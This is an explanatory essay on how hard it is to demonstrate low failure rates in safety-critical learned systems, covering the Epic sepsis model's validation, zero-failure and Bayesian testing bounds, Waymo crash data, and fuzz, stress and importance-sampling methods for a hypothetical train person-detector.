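$$P_{\text{miss}} + 20 \times \frac{0.99}{0.01} \times P_{\text{false alarm}} = P_{\text{miss}} + 1980\,P_{\text{false alarm}}$$

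With these weights, one false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66 to the score. If NIST applied the weights as published, the example model's 0.069 means that it raised no false alarms and missed about 7 percent of the events. Such weights might suit a dispatcher with thousands of camera feeds, but they would be dangerous for the train, where missing a person is far worse than stopping needlessly.

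Withholding test data prevents contamination but does not make a test representative. The people in the public-safety videos follow a script, mostly at a distance from the camera. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, and NIST does not endorse any product it tests. The three tests also score models without the equipment and operators around them. In its road map, NIST (2026) aims to offer hundreds of tasks and enough security for sensitive but unclassified data. The rail company could then offer its own withheld images as a test, though NIST will accept very few such tests at first.

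### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already seen how a widely used model performs on data its developer did not choose. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

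Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news article from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

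*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The study defined sepsis by clinical criteria and counted only scores from before onset. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 percent), and only about one in eight of the 6,971 stays it flagged involved sepsis. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

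Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic said the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before use. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more patients. The choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold, but the lack of local tuning might explain part of it.

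Much of the gap arose because Epic had taken its labels from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from the moment clinicians intervened. These choices are separate from distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use, although people often cite this case as an example of it. According to IHPI, the Michigan researchers did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

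Leakage also affected the model's measured performance. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the same model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered any treatment or test that suggested they suspected it. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its scores partly reflected what doctors already suspected. Some of the fall may come from the smaller amount of data available early in a stay, but the patients were the same throughout, so differences between hospitals cannot explain it.

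*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of distribution shift. The study used the same definition and method at four health systems, and the old model's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

The study mainly examined the second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Across 227,091 hospital encounters, its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported. It beat the old version at every site and performed almost as well before clinicians recognised the sepsis. All four hospital systems had retrained it, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the new design and how much from local data. The score at which it caught 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so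 a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. Even when the model was set to catch only 60 percent of cases, 74 to 87 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

Wong and colleagues also had to leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour without a blood count, because the model gives these patients no reliable score. This removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so the AUC describes only the patients who remained.

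Black-box access was enough to discover that the first version performed badly, because the hospital had the scores and knew which patients fell ill. To explain why, the researchers needed outside-the-box information about how Epic had defined its labels.

### Measuring coverage

No accepted measure tells a tester how well a test set covers the operating conditions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a score can depend on the mix of cases. The study evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model at a Massachusetts hospital group, with the model trained on patients from 2023 and tested on patients from 2024. Its AUC was 0.89 under the definition it was trained on, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two other common definitions. But about two thirds of the encounters were people the emergency department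 sent home, very few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital, the AUC was 0.75, which is the more relevant figure for a hospital that wants warnings on its wards.

Testers can correct for a wrong mix of conditions in the test set if they know the right one. If $r_g$ is the miss rate in condition $g$ and $w_g$ is the share of real encounters in that condition, the overall rate is $\sum_g w_g r_g$. Suppose the train's detector misses 1 person in 100,000 by day and 1 in 2,000 at night. A test set with 5 percent night encounters gives an overall rate of 0.000035, well within the limit of 0.0001. If 30 percent of real encounters happen at night, the true rate is 0.000157 and the detector fails. Testers can easily make this correction once someone has counted the night encounters, but they can't make it for snow if the test set contains none, or for a condition that nobody recorded.

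DoD requires testers to define when testing is adequate, and it gives two example measures without setting a threshold for either. The first is how similar the test set is to the training set. A very similar test set mainly rewards memorization, but a dissimilar one may be irrelevant. Images of random noise, for example, would differ more from the training set than anything a train will meet. The second measure compares the test set with the operating environment, including which combinations of features appear in each. It is closer to what a tester wants to know, but it requires a good sample from the environment, and anyone with a large random sample of real encounters could test on that sample directly.

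Statistical comparisons can also overlook rare conditions, which may well cause most of the misses. Testers might train a second model to tell test images from field images and be reassured if it cannot. But a condition that arises once in 10,000 encounters will be absent from about 90 percent of samples of 1,000.

Silent testing avoids some of these problems. Dutta and colleagues had the model score patients every 15 minutes without showing clinicians the results. The rail company could likewise run the detector on trains that still have drivers. Its test data would then include the real mix of conditions, at least for that season and those lines. The company would still have to watch for later shifts in use, and with 500 encounters a year, it would wait a long time for the rare ones.

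### Synthetic data

Simulated images are the obvious way to fill the gaps. A simulator can place a child on the track in snow at dusk 1,000 times without endangering anyone, and because it sets the child's exact position, the labels are correct. It can also change only the snow, which shows whether snow causes the misses. DoD allows synthetic data even in the independent test set, as long as the test plan states which data are real. It expects simulation to help with infrequent and dangerous conditions.

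The main objection to simulated test data is that it differs systematically from real data. A detector may pass or fail because of how the software draws snow, in ways that don't match real snow. If the supplier used the same software to make training images, the test set also favours the supplier's model. A simulator also contains only the hazards that someone programmed into it, so it cannot reveal the ones nobody listed.

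Synthetic encounters also don't show how often each kind of encounter happens on the real line. If the engineers generate 10,000 scenes and the detector misses 20 people, the rate of 1 in 500 depends on which scenes they chose, and nobody can convert it into misses per year without those real frequencies. The rail company should therefore report simulated and real results separately. It can check the simulator by staging a few hundred night encounters with dummies, recreating each one in software and comparing the misses case by case. Close agreement would justify some trust in simulated scenes similar to the staged ones, but much less in simulations of a blizzard that no camera on the line has recorded.

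## How much testing a low failure rate demands

Suppose the rail company has ideal test data, with real encounters in the right mix and correct labels. It still has to work out how many encounters it needs before it can claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the detector misses at most 1 person in 10,000. A short calculation gives the answer and also shows that no test can support some claims.

### The zero-failure bound

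Let $p$ be the probability that the detector misses a person in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the chance of $n$ encounters in a row without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The company wants a test that a detector at or above the limit would pass at most 5 percent of the time, so it needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the exact requirement is 29,956 encounters without a miss. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the company needs about 46,000 encounters.

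At 500 encounters a year, the company would need about 60 years to reach 29,956. The claim also requires the system to pass separately for each subgroup. If 5 percent of the people on the track are lying down, the company would need about 1,200 years to encounter enough of them.

The company could instead plan a longer test that allows one miss, which takes about 47,400 encounters, or two, which takes about 63,000. It has to choose in advance. If it plans for no misses, sees one and then extends the test to 47,400 encounters, a detector exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass and will pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses the zero-failure formula to decide when to stop test driving, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). If the vehicle behaves hazardously before the end and the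 behaviour is severe enough, the developers must modify the system and start a new test.

The zero-failure test protects the public from a bad detector, but it also rejects many good ones. A detector that misses 1 person in 20,000 is twice as good as the limit requires, yet it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 29,956 encounters without a miss. One that misses 1 in 100,000 fails the test a quarter of the time. A detector must be about 58 times better than the company's claim to have a 95 percent chance of passing.

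### Three billion hours

The same formula works for systems that run continuously, with hours in place of encounters. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour takes about 3 billion hours of operation without one. That is 342,000 years of continuous operation for one unit, or 34 years for 10,000 units.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA conclude that testing cannot establish failure rates below 10^-7 per hour, which they call "ultrareliability". Their example is a system that is allowed a 10^-9 probability of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10^10 hours. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.1 million years when testing one unit and 114 years when testing 10,000.

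They allow an exception for a system that receives one input a day and that testers can run on a new input every tenth of a second, which would need only 1.3 years of testing. The exception does not cover flight control, which takes ten or more inputs every second. The train detector is closer to it, because people on the track are rare and a computer could replay 29,956 recorded encounters in a day. But someone would first have to record or simulate those encounters and know the right answer for each.

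Littlewood and Strigini, also in 1993, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean test says about the future. Suppose a tester starts out treating all failure rates as equally likely and then watches the system run for $t$ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another $s$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

If a system has run for a thousand hours without failing, we can be 50% confident that it will run for another thousand without failing. The chance that it will run for a billion hours without failing is about one in a million.

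### Why repairs and backups do not rescue the claim

A program's failure rate falls as developers find and fix faults. Reliability growth models fit a curve to this fall and extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. The flight in their example, at ten inputs a second, requires a probability of about 3 × 10^-15. According to the fitted curve, programmers would reach that level after removing 23 bugs, but the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. The estimates for the other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Extrapolating such a curve is even riskier for a learned model, since retraining can add new errors while it removes old ones.

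Redundancy looks more promising because, if errors are independent, it appears to let testers prove ultrareliability with a feasible amount of testing. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority, so that it fails only if at least two versions err on the same input. If each version independently errs once in a million runs, a rate testers can measure, at least two will err together in about 3 × 10^-12 of runs. At one run per second, that is about 10^-8 failures per hour.

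The result of this calculation depends entirely on the independence assumption. Without it, the same three versions could fail together anywhere from never to about once in 100 hours. To narrow that range, testers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, but if the system is as good as required, joint failures are too rare to measure. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. After 100 years of testing, the tester would most likely have seen no joint failure and might conclude that the versions were independent. The calculated failure rate would then be more than 300 times too low.

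Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that although such experiments can refute independence where failures are common, they can never confirm it where failures are rare.

The rail company would face the same problem with two learned detectors. If each misses 1 person in 100, and the misses are independent, the pair misses 1 in 10,000. If one in ten of each detector's misses has a cause that makes both fail, such as a person in deep shadow, the pair misses about 1 in 1,000. The company would have more reason to expect independent misses if it paired the camera with lidar, which does not depend on daylight. The second sensor may well make the train much safer, but the company still cannot prove the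 combined miss rate by multiplying the two sensors' separate rates.

### What the bound takes for granted

The formula $3/p$ is so simple that people use it where it does not apply. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe developers of industrial software who infer a safety level from the number of failure-free hours in their logs. They warn that this generally won't work because the mathematics depends on conditions that rarely hold. Four of these conditions matter most for the train.

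The test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in service. Otherwise a detector can pass and still exceed the limit, as in the earlier example with too few night encounters. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be identical, not merely similar. In one of their examples, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode. The operating records do not contain that combination, so nobody could tell from them that the software will stop doing its job whenever a new user enters it. The relevant input may also be something that nobody thinks of as an input. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but the program soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

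The system must also stay the same throughout the test. If the company retrains the detector every month, each version is tested on about 42 people. If a version misses none of them, that shows only that its miss rate is below about 7 percent.

Dependence between trials is easy to overlook. Suppose the company stages its 29,956 encounters over 300 nights, and the detector misses every dummy on nights with bad weather and none on other nights. The company then effectively has 300 trials, so a record with no misses limits the miss rate only to about 1 percent. Software that carries information from one run to the next causes a similar problem, so Ladkin and Littlewood want proof that the program restarts from the same state each time.

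Finally, testers must notice every failure. If they notice only 80 percent of misses, they need about 37,400 clean encounters instead of 29,956. If they rely on the detector's own log, they may notice none, because a detector that misses a person records an empty track. The company needs a separate record of who was there, for example from a driver or a second sensor.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

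The zero-failure bound requires the same 29,956 encounters whether the supplier has built reliable detectors for decades or started last month. Bayesian inference can take the supplier's record into account. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible miss rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Classical confidence describes how often a procedure would let a bad detector pass, while Bayesian confidence is the probability that this particular detector meets the limit.

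Nobody can justify a probability for every possible miss rate, yet when the test contains no failures, the answer depends heavily on those probabilities. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the miss rate is no more than $\varepsilon$". Many priors fit such beliefs, so the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test and reports that confidence.

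The worst prior is easy to find for a clean test. Let $b$ be the limit and $\theta$ the assessor's prior confidence that the miss rate is at most $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $b$. The worst prior puts the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, the least favourable value the belief allows. It puts the rest just above $b$, because a detector that barely exceeds the limit is the bad detector most likely to survive the test. After $n$ clean encounters, the confidence that the detector meets the limit is at least

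$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

As a toy case, suppose the assessor's belief is that the train detector never misses anyone, so $\varepsilon = 0$. The number of clean encounters that gives 95 percent confidence in the limit of 1 in 10,000 depends strongly on the strength of that belief:

| Prior confidence that the detector never fails | Clean encounters needed |
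|---|---|
| 10% | About 51,400 |
| 50% | About 29,400 |
| 90% | About 7,500 |
| 95% | None |

It is implausible that a learned detector is perfect, but a weaker belief still reduces the amount of testing needed. An assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the detector misses at most 1 person in 20,000 needs about 14,900 encounters without a miss, half as many as the classical test requires.

In the last row of the table, the assessor starts out confident enough to need no test at all, so an unjustified prior can replace the evidence it was meant to supplement. In the toy case, a single miss also removes the credit gained from the prior, because it disproves the belief that the detector never fails. The assessor has expressed no other belief that favours the detector, so the guaranteed confidence drops to zero, and no number of clean encounters can restore it.

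Doubts about the test itself also limit how much confidence a clean record can give. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to assessors who are not sure that trials are independent. A long clean record may mean that the system is good, or that the test cases were too easy or the testers missed failures. Under the worst prior, clean results first raise confidence and later lower it, as a flawed test becomes a more likely explanation for the record. For a system that might be perfect, confidence levels off instead of falling. If the rail company's assessor is 90 percent sure that the detector never fails and 5 percent sure that failures come in clusters, confidence levels off at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or 94.7 percent, and never reaches 95 percent however long the test runs. More encounters of the same kind cannot settle this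 doubt, but checking how the company staged and scored the test might.

### Where could a prior come from?

The obvious source for a prior is the supplier's track record. Suppose the supplier has built 20 similar detectors and all of them met the limit. If they are a fair sample of what the supplier produces, we can be 95 percent confident that at least 86 percent of its detectors meet the limit. But establishing that the 20 detectors met it takes about 30,000 encounters for each one. Using the prior therefore moves the testing to earlier products, and it helps only if the new detector resembles them, which a new network trained on new data may not.

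Prior knowledge can also come from evidence about the model itself. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) set out to supply the prior knowledge that earlier work had assumed. Their method divides the possible inputs into small regions and estimates how often the model errs in each one, including on slightly altered inputs. It then weights each region by how often its inputs will occur in use to give a probability of error per random input. Dong and colleagues tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. It treats the model as a black box, so the rail company could apply it without the supplier's parameters. However, the weights depend on an estimate of the operating conditions, which the company lacks for rare conditions such as snow. The company must also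 avoid using the same encounters for both the prior and the test.

A prior is probably easiest to defend for a part that is not learned, such as an emergency brake triggered by lidar. Engineers can verify such a part by conventional means, and the record of similar parts gives some idea of how often such verification is right. Even then, a new version of the learned model may expose the brake to situations it handles less well. For a learned detector that works alone and that the assessor can only query, I see no published evidence that would justify 90 percent confidence before the test.

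### The miles that driverless cars would need

Driverless cars are the best test of this arithmetic because they are learned systems that have already been used heavily. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure bound to them in 2016. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95 percent confidence that it was no more deadly than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10^-8), or about 275 million, miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the fleet's death rate was 20 percent lower than that of human drivers would take about 5 billion miles.

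*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) repeated the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference, assuming a goal of a car 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was 90 percent sure beforehand that the car met this goal would need 69 million miles without a death, while one who was 10 percent sure would need 476 million.

A single death raises the classical bound from 275 million miles to about 435 million, while the formula of Zhao and colleagues gives about 1.6 billion for the assessor with the strong prior. Under what is now the worst prior, a car that met the goal would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car did not meet it. If the death leads to a redesign, the earlier miles may not count at all.

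Moving the car to a new city also takes more testing than one might expect. Suppose it has driven 69 million miles in the first city without a death. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the car is at least as safe in the second city, it needs another 19 million miles there. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, it needs 170 million, more than in the first city, because the strong prior applied only to the first city.

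### What the fleets' records show

Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The table gives the crash counts implied by Waymo's published figures. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, which reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own count.

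| Harm | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Crash with an airbag deployed | About 437 | About 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Crash with serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06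 for human drivers. Uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between about 60 and 76 percent.

This interval leaves out the uncertainty in the researchers' judgement about which crashes were reportable. If they had classed twice as many Waymo crashes as reportable, the reduction would have been about 37 percent. The results also varied by city, with 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent decisions about which crashes were reportable.

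The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless taxis often travel without passengers, so fewer people are present to be hurt. This probably explains part of the fall in injuries but not most of it, because crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Waymo also reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

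Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. Insurance claims don't depend on police reports. A study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo worked with the insurer on that study, but the results agree with the IIHS study, so it is hard to attribute the whole advantage to one company's choice of method.

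These comparisons cover one company. Other companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies. This can show that a relatively small share of a fleet's crashes happen at intersections, but not whether the fleet crashes less often overall.

### Which harms remain too rare

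The rarer the harm, the more miles it takes to detect a difference. An early comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found fewer injury crashes for Waymo. Conclusions about serious injuries came only with a study at 56.7 million miles, which its authors described as the first of its kind, according to ScienceBlog. Even 271.3 million miles are too few to establish a difference for some types of crash. For example, Waymo had about 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected, a difference that chance could easily explain.

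Deaths also remain too rare to support conclusions. US drivers have caused between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so the national rate would imply three or four deaths over Waymo's mileage. Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths and does not report them separately. Its mileage is now almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths at all, and the count would include people killed when another driver hits a stationary taxi. The national rate also includes freeways and rural roads, which makes it a poor benchmark for city streets.

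Waymo's figures combine all its software releases, so they describe an average over several systems. A new release would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it causes fewer such crashes than human drivers. At its pace in the first half of 2026, the fleet covers that distance in less than a month. But Waymo gets this evidence only after the release is on the road, where any faults it has already put the public at risk.

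Cars are also an easy case for testing, because human drivers crash often enough that their crash rate can be measured and used as a standard. At an assumed average of 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles are about 11 million hours. Even if no failures had occurred in that time, the zero-failure bound would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 × 10^-7 per hour, nearly 300 times the rate that aviation allows for a catastrophic failure.

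## Searching for rare and deliberately caused failures

When ordinary use would take decades to produce enough failures to count, testers can search for them deliberately. Suppose an engineer discovers that the train's detector misses a man in a grey coat crouching beside a grey signal box. That run proves that the failure exists, however the engineer found it, but it does not show how often the detector misses people. To estimate that, the engineer would have to know how likely the test method was to pick each scene. Otherwise, twenty misses in a week of searching could mean that the detector is very poor or that the engineer is good at finding failures.

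A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the detector may be good or the search may be poor. The rail company can check the search by planting faults in a detector and counting how many the testers find, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

### Combinatorial, differential and fuzz testing

DoD's manual on operational testing names combinatorial, differential and fuzz testing as examples of the methods on which test plans should draw.

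Combinatorial testing covers the interactions between conditions systematically. With ten conditions and four settings each, trying everything takes 4^10 = 1,048,576 runs. Covering every pair takes far fewer. There are 45 pairs of conditions with 16 combinations of settings each, or 720 combinations in all, and every run covers 45 of them at once. The minimum cannot be below 16 runs, and a few dozen are enough. With four yes-or-no conditions, five runs replace 16:

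| Run | Night | Rain | Child | Lying down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns of the table contain all four combinations of yes and no. NIST notes that the smallest possible size of such tables is generally unknown, except for those that cover pairs of two-valued conditions.

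The method relies on failures having simple causes. In one web server, a single value triggered about 40 percent of the failures, and three or fewer values together accounted for almost 90 percent, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*. The tests can miss the remaining failures. None of the five runs above includes a child lying on the track on a rainy night. Random tests can also do better than tests designed to cover all pairs, as Kuhn, Kacker and Lei found when they used equal numbers of each to look for deadlocks in a network simulator.

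Combinatorial testing prevents testers from forgetting a combination of conditions, but with a learned model, one run is little evidence of how reliable the system is in those conditions.

Differential testing runs similar systems on the same input and treats a disagreement as a sign of a fault. The rail company could feed months of unlabelled video to detectors from two suppliers and have people look only at the frames where the detectors disagree. This saves a great deal of labelling, but it cannot reveal a person both detectors miss.

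Fuzz testing feeds a system large numbers of random and unexpected inputs. Many fuzzers also use the results to choose the next inputs. They start with a few input scenes, change them slightly, run the system, keep the altered scenes that brought it closer to failure, and change those again.

### When nobody knows the right answer

A fuzzer can easily check whether a simulated train has hit someone. Checking whether a detector has misread a newly generated image is harder, because the image has no label. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a label by checking a relation between the outputs for two related inputs. If the detector finds a person in an image, it should also find one in the mirror image. If a model estimates the train's stopping distance, the estimate should not fall when the speed rises. A violation proves that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not necessarily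 which one.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports checks of this kind on small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The competition included 50 monotonicity properties, which require an output to move in one direction as an input rises, and four of the tools found violations of all 50. The results do not show how many of these violations would matter in flight. Consistent answers can also be wrong, as when a detector that never reports anyone passes the mirror test every time.

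### Six search methods compared

Since about 2018, researchers have proposed many ways to guide such searches, often without comparing them with plain random testing. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. One controller drove a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each method had 12 hours to make it fail, by colliding or by not reaching its destination in time. The table shows averages over five repetitions.

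| Method | Tests run | Distinct failures | Share of tests | Types of failure behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 291 | 15.2% | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2,175 | 195 | 9.0% | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2,380 | 188 | 7.9% | 10.4 |
| Random testing | 2,377 | 157 | 6.6% | 6.2 |
| CureFuzz | 2,217 | 140 | 6.3% | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2,067 | 77 | 3.8% | 8.4 |

Two of the five specialised methods did worse than random testing. MDPFuzz found the most failures, but they involved only two types of behaviour, and its results varied widely between repetitions. The starting scenes that led to failures hardly overlapped between methods, so a company that relies on one fuzzer will probably miss many failures that others would find. Combining approaches can help. *Dynasto* (2026) paired a learned adversary with an evolutionary search over starting conditions and found over 22 percent more failure patterns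 than its baselines.

The share of tests that failed is close to the car's failure rate only for random testing. Random testing's 6.6 percent roughly matches the 7.2 percent that Kang and colleagues measured beforehand on 1,000 random scenes. MDPFuzz's 15.2 percent depends more on how MDPFuzz chooses its tests than on how often the car fails.

Even the random figure depends on what counts as a failure. Any driver would fail in an impossible scene, so Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, more reliable controller completed the same task. This use of differential testing filters out impossible scenes, but also possible ones in which both controllers fail.

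Kang and colleagues then retrained a simulated walking robot on the failures each method had found. After the robot trained on QDFuzz's failures, a second QDFuzz search found 41.5 percent fewer. But MDPFuzz found 31 percent more than before, and the robot's failure rate on 1,000 random scenes rose from 1.6 to 1.9 percent. Chance could explain that small rise, but the random scenes showed no sign of the large improvement that the second QDFuzz search suggested. A developer who repairs a system and then checks it with the same search tool can easily be misled. Although SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest failures, retraining on them reduced the number that each of the six methods found afterwards.

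### Adaptive stress testing

A search can also look for the most likely way to fail, which is more useful than a collision that requires absurd bad luck. In adaptive stress testing, a second learning program plays the adversary. At each moment of a simulation it chooses a disturbance $a_t$, such as an error in the measured position of another vehicle, and it receives a score at the end:

$$\sum_t \log p(a_t) - \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there was a collision}\\ \alpha + c\,d_{\min} & \text{if there was none}\end{cases}$$

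Here $p(a_t)$ is the probability density of the disturbance, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between the vehicles, and $\alpha$ and $c$ set the size of the penalty. The sum is the log-probability of the whole sequence of errors if the errors are independent, so improbable errors lower the score. The distance term rewards near misses, so the adversary can learn from them before it causes its first collision. If the penalty is large enough, the most likely sequence of errors that ends in a crash gets the highest score.

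Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied adaptive stress testing to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with random noise, the truck never collided. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 runs.

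The adversary tended to settle on one pattern of errors, so Warner and colleagues also tried a diffusion model. They used it to generate sequences of errors, kept the 30 percent that brought the vehicles closest together, retrained the model on those and repeated the process. This caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and resulted from much more probable errors. The researchers judged four of the collisions to be physically unavoidable and attributed the other five to the planner.

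The random runs produced no failures, which gives an upper bound of about 0.15 percent on the collision rate under the assumed noise. The two searches show that the rate is not zero. None of the earlier percentages estimates how often the truck would crash. To narrow the range between zero and the upper bound, testers have to correct for the way they searched.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes that correction. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scene $x$ in real use and $q(x)$ the probability with which the testers generate it. They choose $q$ to make failures common, and then weight each failure by how much they exaggerated its probability:

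$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure in } x_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Making failures more likely can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. With ordinary sampling, the relative standard error of a small failure rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so testers need 100 failures to get an error of 10 percent. If the true rate is 10^-6, that takes about 10^8 trials. If they make every failure exactly 10,000 times more likely, one trial in 100 fails and 10,000 trials are enough. To correct for the increase, they count each of the 100 failures as one ten-thousandth of a failure, which gives an estimated rate of 100 × 10^-4 / 10^4 = 10^-6.

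*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) explains that, mathematically, the sampler must be able to produce every kind of failure. In practice, it must also produce each important kind often enough to appear in the test. Suppose the train's detector misses people in deep shadow at a rate of 10^-6 and people in snow at a rate of 3 × 10^-6, for a total of 4 × 10^-6. The company knows about the shadow problem, so it builds a sampler that makes misses in shadow 10,000 times more likely. Under this sampler, misses in snow are still rare, at one in 100,000 trials.

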